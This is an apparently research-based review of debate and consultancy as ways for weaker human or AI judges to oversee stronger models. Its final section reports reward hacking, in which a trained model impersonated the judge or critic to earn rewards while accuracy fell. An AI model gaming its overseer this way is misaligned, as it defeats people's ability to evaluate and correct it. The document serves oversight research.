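Debate can lower a judge's accuracy and still improve oversight if the judge accepts fewer correct answers but far fewer wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In open debate, the judge accepts 85% and 50%. The judge's accuracy drops from 83% to 79%, but J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, rises from 0.15 to 0.35. Debate would be worse for someone who just wanted the answer but much better for someone using the verdicts to train the model.

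A model's own mistakes also seem harder to catch than mistakes researchers assign to it. Judges were less accurate when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when it had been told to defend one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, experiments with assigned answers overstate how well a judge would catch real errors.

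### People checking a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, included the deference baseline in two studies with human judges. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and chose the questions so that always deferring to it would score exactly 75%.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned a chatbot, then answered again. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.007), so people would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time.

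The arguments made no significant difference overall. People who read them scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The readers did better on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of J. Each participant had one question on which the model was wrong, and participants got 72 of those 192 (38%) right. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have got about 82% of the other questions right. That gives a J of about 0.2, compared with zero for always deferring to the model. If their first guesses were equally accurate on both kinds of question, J was already about 0.1 before anyone spoke to the chatbot.

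Even the 38% should be interpreted with care. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the chatbot gave the participant the right answer, although it had been wrong when the researchers tested it. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what they learned, or both. Catching contradictions is real oversight, but a more consistent model would give people fewer chances to do it.

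The second study addressed the complaint that people had too little time and nothing to check the AI against. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them test that answer.

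| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone (the deference baseline) | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research suggestions | 73% |
| People with web research and no AI | 73% |

If the baseline were the participants' first impressions, which were only slightly better than guessing, every method in the table would appear to add more than 20 points. The last row shows that web research without any AI could produce nearly all of that gain. However, the researchers recruited that group separately, and because it had only ten members and their scores varied widely, its true average could easily be eight points higher or lower. Two of the ten scored about 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answer.

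Seeing the answer first may have done some harm. After doing their research, people grew more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they found support for some of its claims and took that as evidence for its conclusion. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias and point out that it could affect any oversight method if the judge knows, or can guess, what the model would say.

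Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The result is therefore evidence against this particular kind of help, but much weaker evidence about debate, which the second study did not test.

The deference baseline was also rather weak in one respect, because Recchia and colleagues used an untrained consultant. Fabien Roger, who proposed open consultancy in 2024, wanted researchers to train the consultant to be convincing, as ordinary training on human approval might do. Recchia and colleagues still found the baseline hard to beat.

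### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone, on both a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and a reading test. This result passes both the direct-answer and the deference baseline, but it could occur without anyone evaluating what the model said.

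Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers on a four-option exam, recognizes which ones they know, and guesses the rest. Alone, they score 47.5%. A model scores 65%, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and those they don't. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, the pair score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 75.5%

The pair beat the model by 10.5 points, but the person catches mistakes only on questions they could already answer. The gain equals the share of answers the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate. It falls to 1.5 points if the model reaches 95% accuracy, and to zero if the model learns everything the person knows.

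Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs of this strategy. On about 400 exam answers, people who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a replication of similar size, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who sent more than one message were significantly less likely to be right. If careful questioning had produced the gains, one might expect them to be right more often.

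The negative correlation between conversation length and accuracy isn't conclusive. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the correlation could be negative even if questioning helped on every question. The reading test showed no such correlation, so the explanation may not apply there.

Researchers could calculate a selective-deference baseline by recording each person's answer and confidence before the conversation, keeping the confident answers, and replacing the others with the model's. They would choose the confidence cutoff using separate questions. Only accuracy above that baseline would be evidence that the conversation helped people judge the model. The first study by Recchia and colleagues collected the necessary information, but its participants knew so little about the topics that selective deference would probably have added little.

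### When judges start below chance

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured people's beliefs before and after a debate instead of using a separate direct-answer group. The questions were about scientific and technical advances such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people had built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they had not. They then chose between two more specific claims, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

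Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028), but did not meaningfully change among the 80 who questioned a consultant (51.3% to 48.8%). Confidence rose in both groups, and more in the consultant group.

The starting score of 41.3% is below the 50% that guessing would produce because the researchers aimed for about half of the judges to hold the false general belief and wrote each false claim to fit it. Someone who thinks nobody has built a supersonic aircraft will probably reject the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. People with the false general belief chose the right specific claim only 20% of the time.

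Starting below chance makes an improvement easier to obtain. A debate that left everyone guessing at random would raise accuracy to 50%, and that increase alone would be more than half of the 16-point rise. The final score of 57.6% is also not clearly above chance, since with 92 people its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%.

The individual changes are better evidence for debate than the final average. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong claim, 19 (35%) switched to the right one. Of the 38 who started with the right claim, 4 (11%) switched to the wrong one. If the debate had merely confused people, the two groups should have switched at similar rates. With the consultant, 41% of those who started wrong switched and 44% of those who started right did, as one would expect if people were following an adviser who was wrong half the time.

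The gain also depends on how many judges start with each belief. Accuracy rose by 24 points among judges with the false general belief and by 9 points among those with the true one. If 80% of judges had started with the true belief and each group had responded as it did in the study, accuracy would have risen from about 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points. Carro and colleagues report the two groups separately, so readers can work out the gain for other populations.

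The two groups were not perfectly matched. The consultancy group started ten points higher, had fewer people with the false belief, and had average pay about a third lower. The groups' final scores differed by 9 points, which could be due to chance. A third group that read a short factual page on the topic would have shown whether people needed two opposing arguments or just some information.

The study also has no deference baseline, because the researchers did not measure how often Opus 4.5 would choose the right claim. It probably would have done so very often, since Gemini 3 Flash, which served as a weaker judge, was right 92.9% of the time with no help. If Opus did about as well, people would have scored some 35 points higher by asking it for the answer than by reading its debates. That comparison assumes an honest model, though. Debate is meant for a model that the judge can't trust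 to give its real opinion, and deferring to such a model would fail badly.

The AI judges started much higher than the people, and debate had mixed effects on them:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

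Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma ended up guessing on questions it could often answer alone, so here the direct-answer baseline shows real harm.

The paper's title contrasts people with AI models, but the comparison is uneven. A judge that starts at 93% has little room to improve, and every AI judge in the table except Gemma finished well above the people. Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing the models to hold true or false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, while the other commercial models showed no significant change. A model playing a role may not revise its beliefs the way a mistaken person does, especially when it is also instructed to change its mind if the arguments are good enough.

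### A critic for a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate without assigned sides. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker judge then rules the solution correct or incorrect. The paper mainly compares this setup with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

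They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge who always defers to the proposer. On the programming problems, the strongest proposer was right about 74% of the time, so a judge who accepted every solution would be about 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 42%.

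| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

The original judge prompt also lowered the baseline for Qwen3.5-122B. A simpler prompt raised the consultancy score and left the debate score almost unchanged, which halved the apparent benefit of debate. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the two largest gains may also be too high.

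The experiments also included an answer-only baseline. In it, the consultant gives its solution but gets no further turns to explain it, according to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the same experiments. This baseline turned out to predict when debate would help. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the answer-only judge was. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge had little to gain from listening to the critic.

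Judges in the successful pairs also nearly always checked the solution themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In the other pairs, judges checked much less often when there was a critic. For gpt-oss, the rate of checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. With only five pairs, the experiment can't separate the effect of a better critic from that of a more careful judge.

On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant doubled the amount of argument but did not match the results of debate, so debate's benefit did not come from extra computing alone. Later rounds of debate also made little difference. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so much of the debate in this experiment amounts to a single independent review.

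In the successful pairs, the judges' macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, so accepting the critic's verdict every time would have worked about as well as having a judge. This second deference baseline is easy to overlook because the proposer is the more obvious model to defer to. A judge who checks the work might still catch a critic that lies, but the experiment didn't test this because its critics were meant to give correct verdicts.

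The best format may also depend on how strong the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which the two models try to settle their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 arguing, the cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge and about 3% worse for two stronger ones. Debate can lower a judge's accuracy, as it did for Gemma 7B in 2024, so a format that beats debate may still not help the judge. The comparison therefore needs a direct-answer baseline.

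### Training a model with debate

These experiments all used debate to help a judge evaluate a finished answer, but debate's inventors also meant it as a way to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one version, the judge assessed solutions without a critic. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

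Training against the judge alone led to reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. Rewards kept rising as accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Run | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
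| Trained on the judge's verdicts alone, at its best | 72.6% |
| Trained with debate, at its best | 74.7% |
| Trained on true answers, at its best | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, measured from the run trained on the judge alone. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is normally measured from the judge's own score, which gives 0.76 for debate and 0.56 for the run trained on the judge alone. The 45% figure is stricter and isolates what the critic added. It is uncertain, since the published confidence bounds imply a 95% interval from about 17% to 74%, but debate's lead over the judge alone is clear.

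The 45% is not net recovery, because both runs used the judge's verdicts. The model started slightly below the judge's 66.7%, and some of its early improvement may not have required a judge. Majority-vote rewards improved one Qwen model on a mathematics test nearly as much as rewards based on true answers did. If majority-vote rewards raised the model in the debate study to 74%, the net recovery of debate training would be about 0.22.

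Comparing peak scores favors the judge-only run, because a developer without true answers could easily train past the peak, and would lose less by doing so with debate. But the debate run used a quarter of the judge-only run's learning rate, and only half of its training went into solving problems. Slower learning might by itself delay reward hacking, so the comparison also needs a judge-only run with the debate run's learning rate.

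In preliminary runs with critics that did not learn, results were similar to or worse than those from training on the judge alone. This control is useful because it removes the critic's training but keeps the extra text that the judge reads.

The critic also learned the bad habits of using bold type and capital letters and demanding that the judge reject the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that this matters less than it seems, because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the problem solver. Solution accuracy is therefore the measure that counts, and judge accuracy, which most earlier studies reported, is only a means to it.

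Even so, the method worked only after the researchers limited the critic's visible text to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. On a task with no answer key, developers could still see the critic winning too often, but they could not directly see the solutions getting worse.
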